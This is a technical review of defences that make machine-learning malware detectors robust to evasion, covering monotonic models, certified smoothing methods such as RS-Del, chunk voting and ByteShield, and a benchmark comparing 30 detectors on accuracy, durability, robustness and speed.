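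| Model | Accuracy | Detection rate | Evasion by added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Non-negative byte sequences | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

MalConv suits this method because added content can raise but never lower the maxima it keeps. Forbidding negative weights in the later stage should therefore reduce evasion to zero.

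The remaining 0.6% came from the filler that brings short files up to MalConv's fixed input length. The network had learned to count this filler as weak evidence of malice, probably because malicious files in the training set were shorter on average. Added content replaced some of the filler and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes had the same effect. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing this by forcing the filler's entry in the lookup table to zero.

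Even so, the idea has been hard to put into practice. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies that found the non-negative MalConv still vulnerable to appended content. Its own detector analyzes a graph of a program's function calls, and it resisted added code only when both main parts of its network had non-negative weights.

Other researchers had the idea at about the same time. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) began with a network that added content could not fool, then loosened the weight restrictions to recover accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic* (2018) applied monotonic networks to records of running programs, so that further activity by a program could never make it look less malicious.

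### Running a monotonic detector beside an ordinary one

A company can use both kinds of detector together. Incer and colleagues also tested a combination that flags a file if either detector does. It caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%, almost the same as the ordinary detector alone on that data. The monotonic part caught 56% by itself, and no combination of the easy changes could stop it from flagging those files. An attacker might still evade detection on the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught. Because false alarms from both detectors count toward the same limit, each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

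Microsoft described a similar arrangement in its own antivirus product in 2019 and credited Incer and colleagues with the idea. It had deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018 and by then had three, running in the cloud alongside ordinary models. One of the three was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft says that monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, but it doesn't say how much less or give a false alarm rate.

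The figure of 200,000 devices is good evidence that the method is practical at scale. It is weaker evidence that attackers were adding harmless content to evade Microsoft's other models, because two different models will always disagree about some files. Incer and colleagues' either-or rule extends the monotonic model's guarantee to the whole system. Microsoft instead uses another learned model to combine the outputs, which may not preserve the guarantee, because lower scores from the ordinary models could outweigh the monotonic model's score.

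Microsoft's main example concerns digital signatures. LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019, carried a valid signature, and attackers often obtain certificates by posing as real businesses. Microsoft's monotonic models therefore ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues had considered a trusted signature practically impossible for a malware author to get, but they trusted only publishers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in their data and no malicious ones, and they checked the list by hand. A stolen key from a listed publisher would have helped an attacker against their detector, but a certificate in the name of an obscure business would not.

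### Why two monotonic parts are enough

Gimenez and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. As in their definition of robustness, *P* ≼ *P*′ means that allowed transformations can turn program *P* into *P*′. Every program is reachable from itself, and two successive transformations count as a single transformation. Many pairs of programs are unrelated because neither can become the other, while some are reachable in both directions, for instance when an attacker can swap a function call for an equivalent and back.

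Call the feature mapping φ monotonic if *P* ≼ *P*′ implies φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′), which means that no allowed transformation lowers any feature. The theorem states that a monotonic mapping followed by a monotonic classifier *f* is robust. The proof is short:

1. Take a flagged program *P*, so that *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, and any program *P*′ that the attacker can reach from it.
2. Because the mapping is monotonic, φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′).
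3. Because the classifier is monotonic, *f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P*′)).
4. Therefore *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ τ, and the detector still flags the altered program.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of bytes or steps in the attack, so it suits malware much better than a guarantee with a change budget. It also holds against an attacker who knows the whole model. All the difficulty is in the second step of the argument, which is a claim about programs and attackers that an expert needs to justify.

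### Does the converse give a method?

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that every robust detector amounts to a monotonic one working on different features. They write this as

*f* ∘ φ = (*f* ∘ *h*) ∘ (*g* ∘ φ),

where ∘ means that one function is applied to the output of another. Here *g* converts the original features into new ones, *h* finds original feature values that correspond to given new ones, and *f* ∘ *h* is monotonic.

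But the new feature could be the detector's own score. Then *g* computes the score, *h* maps the score to any feature values that produce it, and *f* ∘ *h* returns the score it is given, so it is monotonic. The equation therefore holds for any detector, including an ordinary MalConv. Robustness matters only for the additional property that the new feature never falls when an attacker makes an allowed change.

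The proof assumes, without proving, that added content never lowers the detector's score. The definition of robustness requires only that the verdict stay the same, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still counts as robust if an attacker lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6. Using the verdict itself as the new feature, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, repairs the proof. The repaired theorem is true, but nobody can compute that feature without already having a robust detector.

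The converse therefore shows that suitable features exist but gives no way to find them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of Android malware, cites it as proof that monotonicity is necessary for robustness to additions. The claim is correct for verdicts, where it only restates the definition, but not for scores. The converse still gives some reason for optimism. If an accurate robust detector exists, so does an equally accurate monotonic one, and the accuracy that monotonic detectors have lost so far is due to the features they use.

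### Forty features against thousands

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs of tampering such as an altered MS-DOS header. They compared this set with the much larger EMBER set, training on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless files. They ran eight black-box attacks, for up to a minute each, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. They measured robustness as the share of those files that no attack got past the detector.

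They measured ordinary performance by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect ranking.

| Model | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
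| Neural network | 100% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Monotonic network | 100% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Boosted trees | 99.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 100% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 92.7% |
| Random forest | 98.5% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

With the 40 features, both monotonic models resisted every attack, as the theorem predicts, but their AUC was poor. The monotonic network's was 69.0%, which means it scored the benign file above the malicious one in nearly a third of pairs. The ordinary network also resisted every attack, and its AUC was 89.9%. So in this test the choice of features accounted for nearly all of the robustness, and the monotonic constraint added only the guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which missed three of 200 files. With a sample of that size, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

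On the EMBER features, the monotonic constraint made the network less robust, cutting the figure from 82.0% to 71.5%. The theorem doesn't apply there because attackers can lower many of the features. The constraint probably reduced robustness because a monotonic model can't raise its score when a feature falls, as happens when added content dilutes a suspicious proportion, whereas an ordinary model can learn that unusually low values are also suspicious.

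An AUC covers all thresholds, including many with far more false alarms than would be acceptable in a product. The results do not show how many malicious files any of these models would catch at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Learning the features from attacks

Choosing 40 features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues designed a network called ERDALT that learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For each example, they subtract the original file's features from the altered file's to get a perturbation vector.

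Suppose a program calls one function three times and a newer equivalent once. If an attacker replaces one of the older calls with the newer one, the counts change from (3, 1) to (2, 2), and the perturbation vector is (−1, +1). A monotonic detector cannot safely use the first count, because the attacker can lower it. It can instead use the sum of the two counts, which is still 4.

ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. Its first layer, *L*, computes weighted sums of the original features, and training penalises it whenever a known perturbation vector gives a negative result. A monotonic network then reads the output of *L*. If an attacker applies *n* transformations with perturbation vectors δ₁ to δₙ, the total change in the output is

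*L*(φ(*P*′)) − *L*(φ(*P*)) = *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The inputs to the monotonic part never fall, so the score never falls either. This proof requires a finite set of possible perturbation vectors, all known during training. It also requires *L* to satisfy the condition exactly, but training only pushes *L* toward satisfying it.

Real features often break the first requirement because the effect of a change depends on the file. Doubling a file's length lowers a 30% share by 15 percentage points but a 10% share by only 5. So Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust and don't claim a certificate for it.

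On the EMBER features, ERDALT reached 96.0% robustness and an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 82.0% and 91.6% for the ordinary network. The first layer alone raised robustness to 91.0%. Adding the monotonic constraint, which was harmful by itself, raised it another five points.

Simpler methods did about as well with the same 1,033 example attacks. Adversarial training made tree-based models resist roughly 95% of attacks with almost no loss of AUC. The best result came from discarding every feature that any example attack had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features lost none of the 200 files and had an AUC of 95.2%. A random forest is not monotonic, so it has no guarantee, but on these figures a designer would have little reason to choose ERDALT over it. However, ERDALT can use some byte and text statistics that the simpler method discards.

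### Attackers and programs outside the guarantee

The guarantee for the 40 features assumes an attacker who cannot rewrite the malware. That may be true of a criminal who rents it, but the author, or anyone else with the source code, can remove an import or restructure the program, which lowers features that the proof assumes can only rise. Herzog and colleagues call the removal of malicious features from working malware an open problem, but they are referring to reliable automatic methods, not to what a patient programmer can do by hand.

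Packing is a more common problem. It hides imports, so it may lower a count of them. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their threat model and suggest dynamic analysis for it. Incer and colleagues' detector should handle packing better because it counts packing as suspicious and also uses records of what the file did in a sandbox.

Gimenez and colleagues tested none of this. All eight of their attacks altered finished program files without access to the model, and the examples used to train ERDALT came from the same software package as the test attacks. ERDALT's 96.0% may therefore overstate its performance against an attacker with a new method. The theorem does not depend on the test, but it covers only transformations that do not lower any feature's value.

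Harmless programs that resemble malware set another limit, as the backup program did in the two-feature example. If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must score it at least as high. Herzog and colleagues measured this overlap on Android apps, using features such as permissions and function calls. With 10,000 possible features, 32% of malicious apps had such a harmless counterpart. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every feature the detector found. More detailed features can therefore reduce the overlap, but attackers may find some of them easier to change.

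In the same study, adding code to a detected app never let it evade a monotonic detector, but monotonicity reduced the F1 scores of three conventional monotonic designs by between 23% and 65%. One reason is that an ordinary network adds up its inputs, so every layer needs non-negative weights. Constraining only the last layer left the network completely open to the white-box attack. Herzog and colleagues instead keep the largest value in each of 200 channels, much as MalConv does, and constrain only the stage after that, so the earlier layers can still learn complicated patterns. This design's F1 score fell by 20%, from 48.1 to 38.4, but it still did better than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

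The study covers only Android, where additions are the main concern and all the features are of one type. For Windows, even the broad 2026 benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, which covers 30 detectors, includes no monotonic ones.

Herzog and colleagues also tested whether monthly retraining could replace the constraint. They let a white-box attacker add code to every malicious app, while the defender labelled the 400 apps with the least certain classifications each month and retrained on them. The F1 score of the unconstrained version fell from 48.1 to 36.7. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the detector misclassified the app with high confidence, which made the app unlikely to be chosen for labelling. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4 throughout. If scores fall in proportion to the share of malware that attackers adapt, the monotonic version scores higher only when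 that share exceeds about 85% for the first attack or 55% for the second. A defender who expects less adaptation would do better to run the monotonic detector alongside an ordinary one than to use it alone.

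## What can be proved about a detector's verdict when bytes are changed?

A monotonic detector's guarantee depends on features that attackers can only increase, so it does not extend to raw bytes. For byte-based networks, researchers have instead sought certificates, which are proofs that no byte change of a stated kind and size can alter the verdict on a given file.

Most proofs about changed bytes concern smoothed detectors. A smoothed detector makes many partial or randomly altered versions of a file, classifies each one separately and combines the verdicts. An attacker's change can affect only the versions in which some of it remains visible. If enough versions are sure to show none of it, the overall verdict cannot change.

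### Certificates and edit distance

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, measure changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another. Comparing files position by position would not work, because one byte inserted at the start shifts everything after it. Almost every position would then differ, although the edit distance is only 1. A detector *f* has a certificate of radius *r* at file *x* if

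*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within edit distance *r* of *x*.

Most of the files within that distance would not run, since a random edit usually breaks a program. Including them makes the certificate harder to obtain but does not invalidate the proof. Checking every file within the distance one by one is impossible, because there are more than 10³⁰⁸ even at a radius of 128 bytes.

A certificate guarantees that the verdict is stable but not that it is correct, so a malicious file that the detector misses can have one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius *r*, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

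### Random deletion

RS-Del deletes each byte of a file independently with probability *p*, usually above 0.9, and passes the remaining bytes to a copy of MalConv trained on files shortened in the same way. It repeats this many times, counts each result as a vote, and flags the file if at least half of the votes are "malicious". Let *m* be the probability that a randomly shortened version of the original file gets a malicious vote. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* bytes.

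1. All *r* replaced bytes vanish with probability *p*ʳ. When they do, the same deletions would have left exactly the same bytes of the original file, so the vote is the same too.
2. In the remaining cases, with total probability 1 − *p*ʳ, at least one replaced byte survives. At worst, all of these cases gave malicious votes before the attack and give harmless ones after it.
3. The new malicious share is therefore at least *m* − (1 − *p*ʳ).
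4. The verdict holds if this is at least one half, which means *p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − *m*.

With *m* = 0.99, the condition becomes *p*ʳ ≥ 0.51. It holds for up to 134 bytes at *p* = 0.995 and up to 22 bytes at *p* = 0.97.

Huang and colleagues' theorem gives the same condition for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, with replacements as the worst case. If the attacker can only add bytes, random deletion removes all *r* of them with probability *p*ʳ and shortens the original file as before, so the malicious share is at least *m* × *p*ʳ. For *m* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.995, this raises the radius only from 134 to 136. If the attacker could only delete bytes, the paper's formula would give a radius of 780, but attackers mostly want to add them.

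Nobody can compute *m* exactly, because the number of possible shortened versions doubles with every byte in the file. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random versions to reach a verdict and another 4,000 to estimate a lower bound on *m* with 95% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of relying on a bound that is too high.

### What random deletion certified

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows files. For the first, Sleipnir2, they took malware from a public repository and harmless files from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages installed. The second is VTFeed, which Lucas and colleagues used for adversarial training.

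| Collection | Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No deletion | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.97 | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.995 | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.999 | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | No deletion | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 0.97 | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 0.99 | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with *p* = 0.995. Accuracy fell much more on VTFeed, by 12 percentage points for a median radius of 68 bytes.

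A better network would not increase the radius much. Even if every vote were malicious, the condition would be *p*ʳ ≥ 0.5, which allows at most 138 bytes at *p* = 0.995, and the median radius is already 137.

A network can recognise malware from a random 0.5% of a file's bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be easy on these collections because some signals, such as file size and byte frequencies, survive deletion. If so, the detector relies on properties that an attacker can easily change by adding content, although the certificate still holds for changes within its radius.

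Lowering the number of votes needed to flag a file strengthens the guarantee for malicious files but weakens it for harmless ones. When 5% of the votes were enough, the median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones. The researchers adjusted the underlying network to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector still missed about 7% of malware. This is a good trade, since attackers have little reason to get a harmless file flagged.

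A radius of 128 bytes is useful against small edits. It covers any change to the 58 unused bytes of the MS-DOS header, which Demetrio and colleagues used to fool MalConv. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran a widely used type of signature scanner on VTFeed files and found that in 83% of its matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the match.

The certificate does not cover larger changes, so only testing can show how the detector handles them. Huang and colleagues tested a version with *p* = 0.97 on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. The table gives the share of files that got past the ordinary network, then the share that got past the smoothed one.

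| Kind of change | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code, white-box | 17,200 bytes | 74% → 57% | 94% → 75% |
| Calculated bytes in unused space, white-box | 34,700 bytes | 58% → 85% | 96% → 44% |
| Added sections from harmless programs, black-box | 2.1 million bytes | 99% → 54% | 76% → 100% |

Smoothing helped in four of the six comparisons and hurt in the other two. Huang and colleagues suspect that such large changes overwhelm the signs that a file is malicious. They call certified robustness against changes of thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge.

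### Can a higher deletion rate certify larger changes?

The formula leaves little room for improvement. When *p* is close to 1, the largest possible radius is about 0.69/(1 − *p*). For a file of *L* bytes, the network sees *k* = (1 − *p*)*L* bytes per vote on average, so the radius as a fraction of the file is at most

*r*/*L* ≈ 0.69/*k*.

To certify its verdict against changes to 1% of a file, the detector has to vote on samples of the file that average 69 bytes, however long the file is. Kolosnjaji and colleagues added 10,000 bytes in their 2018 attack, which is 1% of a one-million-byte file. A proof that the detector resists that attack would require almost all of its votes, each based on about 69 scattered bytes, to identify the file as malware.

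A fixed deletion rate is nevertheless wasteful, because long files can tolerate losing a larger share of their content than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length. In the basic version, the deletion probability is 1 − *k*/*L*, with a minimum for short inputs, so the number of surviving elements stays near *k*. The proof is harder because an attacker who adds content also changes the deletion rate. The researchers handle this by assuming the worst case for which shortened versions supported the original verdict.

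On four text tasks, including spam detection and the identification of unreliable news, the adaptive methods raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. The median number of altered texts that a certificate covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but this figure overstates the improvement because the number of possible texts grows very rapidly with each extra edit. Similarly, RS-Del's 128-byte certificate for a 10,000-byte program covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, but none made by appending 129 bytes to the program.

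The experiments did not include program files. The method would probably help with long programs, because a file ten times as long would get a radius about ten times as large. The ceiling on the radius would still be 0.69/*k* of the file's length.

A low rate keeps more information, but the argument above then proves nothing. Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, masked a random 20% of the bytes instead of deleting them. At that rate the argument cannot certify even one replaced byte, because 0.2 is below 0.5, and the paper offers no certificate. Accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, and the detector did better than ordinary MalConv against several black-box attacks. When content was added in gaps between sections, it caught 81 of 100 altered files, while ordinary MalConv caught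 14. With 100 votes per file, a verdict took 3.4 seconds instead of 0.016.

### Voting by chunks

Attackers usually put their content in a few continuous runs rather than scattering single bytes across a program, since most positions hold something the program needs. Chunk voting takes advantage of this. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chunk-voting detector from MalConv in *DRSM*, and Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to added content in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*.

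In Gibert and colleagues' version, a network learns to classify single fixed-size chunks taken from random places in the training files. To judge a new file, the detector cuts it into consecutive, non-overlapping chunks, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict, counting a tie as malicious. The voting involves no randomness, so the certificate is exact.

Suppose a file of 1,000,000 bytes has 20 chunks of 50,000 bytes, and 15 of them vote malicious. An attacker replaces one continuous run of 100,000 bytes. If the run starts in the middle of a chunk, it touches three chunks. Even if all three switch from malicious to harmless, 12 malicious votes remain against 8, and the verdict holds. In general, a replaced run that can touch Δ chunks cannot change a malicious verdict if

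*n*ₘ ≥ *n*ᵦ + 2Δ,

where *n*ₘ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of malicious and harmless votes. Each switched vote counts twice because one side loses it and the other gains it. In the example, Δ can be as high as 5, which covers a run of 200,000 bytes.

Added content would normally push later bytes across chunk boundaries and could change every vote after it, so Gibert and colleagues first pad the headers and each section to a whole number of chunks. Content added between sections or at the end then fills its own chunks and does not change the others. It can add harmless votes but not remove malicious ones, so the condition weakens to *n*ₘ ≥ *n*ᵦ + Δ. With this padding alone, content inserted in the middle of a section can still shift the rest of that section.

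With 15 malicious votes against 5 benign ones, the detector still flags the file after any ten chunks, or 500,000 bytes, are added. Adding twenty harmless-looking chunks makes the vote 15 against 25, and the file passes. Once the added chunks outnumber the original ones, they can outvote even a unanimous malicious vote, so the certificate can never cover more added content than the file's own length.

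The two kinds of certificate cover different kinds of change. Gibert and colleagues object that the 128 bytes certified by random deletion are far too few, because known attacks use thousands. Huang and colleagues object that DRSM's threat model assumes a single replaced run, which leaves out many published attacks. Both objections are fair. In the example, replacing one byte in each of six malicious chunks could in principle reverse DRSM's verdict, whereas random deletion tolerates well over a hundred scattered bytes.

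Chunk voting also misses some malware that nobody has altered. If a normal program contained one small piece of malicious code, most of its chunks would be classified as benign, so the vote would miss it. MalConv's maximum was designed to catch this kind of file. In a comparison by Gibert and Manya, chunk voting detected less than 96% of malware, with a false alarm rate above 2.5%.

### ByteShield: hiding one part of the file at a time

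Gibert and Manya designed ByteShield, published in December 2025, to avoid both the loss of accuracy and the weakness against large additions. It masks one continuous stretch of the file, classifies the rest, then moves the mask along and repeats. With a mask of half the file and steps of 1%, this produces about 50 votes. The detector flags the file if it classifies at least a set number of masked versions, often just two, as malicious.

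The low threshold makes sense because attackers only try to make malware look harmless. If a file looks harmless except when the mask hides a particular stretch, that stretch may be there to mislead the detector. The network also has to be trained on masked files. With a mask that hides half the file and a threshold of one vote, this training reduced false alarms from 15% of harmless files to 2.4%.

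Gibert and Manya trained every detector they compared on 80% of an 800,000-file set from EMBER and tested it on another 10%. The F1 scores below are for unaltered files.

| Detector | Votes per file | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1 | 98.6 | 0.002 |
| Random deletion, *p* = 0.97 | 100 | 96.3 | 0.192 |
| Chunk voting, 5 chunks | 5 | 96.2 | 0.002 |
| Chunk voting, 50 chunks | 50 | 93.4 | 0.002 |
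| ByteShield, half-file mask, 1% steps | 50 | 98.6 | 0.023 |
| ByteShield, half-file mask, 5% steps | 10 | 98.7 | 0.006 |

Both ByteShield detectors in the table require two malicious votes to flag a file. They match MalConv on ordinary files but take three to eleven times as long to run. For the company that scans about a million files a day, the slower one would take a little over six hours on a single graphics processor to scan a day's files, while random deletion would take more than two days. ByteShield's performance also declined slightly less over time than MalConv's on files collected up to September 2020.

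Gibert and Manya tested robustness by adding content from harmless programs to 500 malicious files and refining it with a black-box search. They put the content at the end of the file, after the headers, in gaps between sections or in up to five new sections. Additions of 10% of the file's length cut MalConv's detection rate from 98% to around 20%. Chunk voting did better with additions of 10% or 20% but caught almost nothing when the added content was as long as the original file. ByteShield did best, especially with masks of 40% or 50%, and still caught files whose additions were spread over several places. Small masks were noticeably less effective because they could not cover the larger additions.

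### Does ByteShield's guarantee hold?

Gibert and Manya call the defence secure by design. They argue that if the mask is larger than the added content, some position of the mask hides all of it, and the network then gives the right answer. This argument holds only if several conditions are met.

The added content has to be in one continuous run, as they acknowledge, because one mask cannot hide additions at both ends of a file. Hiding part of it was often enough in their tests, but a proof cannot depend on that.

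The mask must also be large enough to cover the whole run. Its size is a percentage of the altered file, and an addition of *a* times the original length makes up *a*/(1 + *a*) of that file. A mask covering half the file can therefore hide an addition as long as the original, but not one twice as long, which would fill two thirds of the file. The tests include no additions longer than the original, so they do not show what happens beyond this limit.

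The proof places a mask at every byte, which is far too slow because a file of a million bytes would need 500,000 votes. The mask can move in larger steps. If it is *w* bytes long and moves *s* bytes at a time, every run of up to *w* − *s* bytes is fully covered by at least one mask position. A half-file mask with 1% steps can therefore hide any single run of up to 49% of the altered file.

A more serious problem is that the proof guarantees only one correct vote, but the recommended setting requires two. Only one position of the mask reaches the last byte of the file, so only that position can hide all of the content an attacker appends at the end. The previous position leaves the last 1% of the file exposed. In a file of a million bytes, this is 10,000 bytes, as many as Kolosnjaji and colleagues needed for their attack. Letting the mask slide past the end would fix this for additions somewhat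 smaller than the mask. Lowering the threshold to one vote would also fix it, but with the 2.4% false alarm rate, or 24,000 false alarms a day for the company.

Finally, the proof assumes that the network can recognise the malware from whatever remains visible. If an attacker adds 100,000 bytes to a million-byte program, a half-file mask that hides them also hides 450,000 bytes of the original. A designer could check this assumption for each test file by trying the possible masks, and the share of files that passed would be a true certified accuracy. Gibert and Manya instead rely on their attack tests and say that formal certification "remains challenging". ByteShield is a promising defence, but the argument for it is partial and the evidence is mostly experimental.

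### Do bounds on feature values cover real files?

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to the 2,381 EMBER features instead of the bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50, set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. Boosted trees classify 50 such versions, and the majority decides. From the vote they calculate a radius

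*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*q*),

where σ is the size of the noise, *q* is a cautious estimate of the winning side's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The claim is that the verdict cannot change if the features move by a total distance of less than *R*. With σ = 0.3 and 50 votes, even a unanimous result gives a radius of only about 0.3.

Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem implies that a bound on feature changes can protect real files only if it covers the changes that real alterations cause. File size is one of the EMBER features, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. Without rescaling, appending one byte would change that feature by 1, more than three times the certified distance. Adding an import or section would also change a count by at least 1.

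The proof also has a flaw. The formula comes from a theorem about normally distributed noise on every input, but here each feature appears unaltered in about 72% of the votes. Decision trees split on exact thresholds, so if a tree's threshold lies just above a feature's current value, a shift of 0.01 could reverse the verdict in all those votes. The theorem therefore does not support the stated radius.

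The experiments by Giri and colleagues do not fill the gap. They used software that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. The ordinary boosted trees caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed ones 99.86%, so the rewriting rarely evaded even the ordinary trees. The smoothed trees did much better only when the researchers also added noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, the ordinary trees caught 84.1% and the smoothed ones 99.6%. This shows that the smoothed trees tolerate random errors in the feature list, but nobody had produced program files with those features.

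### How the certified sizes compare with real additions

The table gives the largest change each method could certify for a 1,000,000-byte file in the best case, when every vote on the original file is malicious.

| Method | Kind of change | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, *p* = 0.995, half the votes needed | Any edits, anywhere | 138 bytes |
| Random deletion, *p* = 0.995, 5% of votes needed | Any edits, anywhere | 597 bytes |
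| Chunk voting, 20 chunks | One replaced run | 450,000 bytes |
| Chunk voting, 20 chunks | Added content that fills whole chunks | 1,000,000 bytes |
| ByteShield, half-file mask, 1% steps, one vote needed | One added run | About 960,000 bytes, if the network recognises what remains |

The header changes in Huang and colleagues' tests had median sizes of 17 and 58 bytes, small enough for random deletion's guarantee to cover. Moving code and filling gaps changed tens of thousands of bytes, far more than that guarantee covers. Chunk voting and ByteShield could cover that many bytes in one contiguous block, but such changes are often spread over several places. The added sections, at a median of 2.1 million bytes, exceed every limit in the table, as does packing.

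An attacker can easily double a file's length, so a limit near the file's original length is a weak obstacle for anyone who knows about it. Chunk voting has this limit because harmless votes can cancel malicious ones. A detector could instead flag any file with at least a fixed number of malicious chunks. Adding chunks could not reduce the count of malicious chunks, so the rule would be monotonic, and no amount of content in separate chunks would help the attacker. But long files would be more likely to cause false alarms. If one malicious chunk were enough to flag a file and each harmless chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of looking malicious, a harmless program of 20 chunks would set off an alarm 2% of the time, and one of 200 chunks 18% of the time.

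## Which designs hold up when they are compared on equal terms?

Each study of byte-based, feature-based and smoothed detectors so far used its own files, attacks and false alarm rate, so their results can't be used to rank the designs. Ponte and colleagues built EXE-Bench, which appeared in July 2026, to make a ranking possible. They used the same training files and the same test files for 30 detectors, and timed them all on the same computer.

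### The detectors and their training files

One of the 30 detectors is feature-based and uses boosted trees on EMBER features. Five are ordinary byte-based networks. MalConv reads up to two million bytes of a file, AvastConv and NGramConv read about 500,000, and BBDNN reads 102,400. The fifth, ResNet18, is an image classifier that receives the program's bytes as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale image. The other 24 are smoothed detectors, which Ponte and colleagues made by applying six smoothing methods to each network except ResNet18. Four of the methods take a vote across chunks of the file, one deletes random bytes, and one masks them.

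The training data came from 749,986 Windows files from 2017 or earlier, a little over half of them malicious. Ponte and colleagues trained every detector on a random 80% of the files, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and kept 10% for testing. They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, except in the smoothed detectors, which kept a plain majority vote because another threshold might have interfered with the certificates.

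The comparison excludes adversarial training because of the computing time it requires. The fastest published method had taken 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, about half as many as the comparison used.

### Four scores

Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and its overall score is their average.

Accuracy at release is the F1 score on the test files from 2017 or earlier.

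Accuracy over time, or durability, is the F1 score on later files. Ponte and colleagues sorted these by date into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022 and weighted each period by its number of files:

*T* = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) F1ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of files in period *i* and *n* is the total.

Robustness describes how the detection rate changes as the change budget grows. Ponte and colleagues started with 5,000 unpacked programs from the test files and made three kinds of function-preserving change. They rewrote unused header bytes, inserted a few kilobytes after the headers, or added sections of content from harmless programs, up to several megabytes. A black-box search could query the detector up to 500 times per file. They then ran the altered files past all the other detectors too. If DR(ε) is the detection rate at a budget of ε bytes, the score is

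*R* = (1/ε_max) ∫ DR(ε) dε,

with the integral running from zero to the largest change in the tests, ε_max.

The speed score is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average number of seconds per file on a computer without a graphics processor. A score of 0.87 corresponds to about 0.14 seconds and a score of 0.05 to about 3 seconds.

### The ranking

| Detector | Accuracy | Durability | Robustness | Speed | Average |
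|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDNN, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

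Accuracy at release differs little among these detectors and predicts their other scores poorly. MalConv matches the boosted trees' accuracy of 0.99 but has less than a quarter of their robustness. NGramConv has the second-best durability of all 30 detectors but almost no robustness.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that feature engineering "makes the difference". But their benchmark includes only one feature-based detector, so it cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the boosted trees. In the earlier experiment by Gimenez and colleagues, a neural network on the EMBER features resisted more attacks than boosted trees did, so the trees are probably not the reason for the detector's high score.

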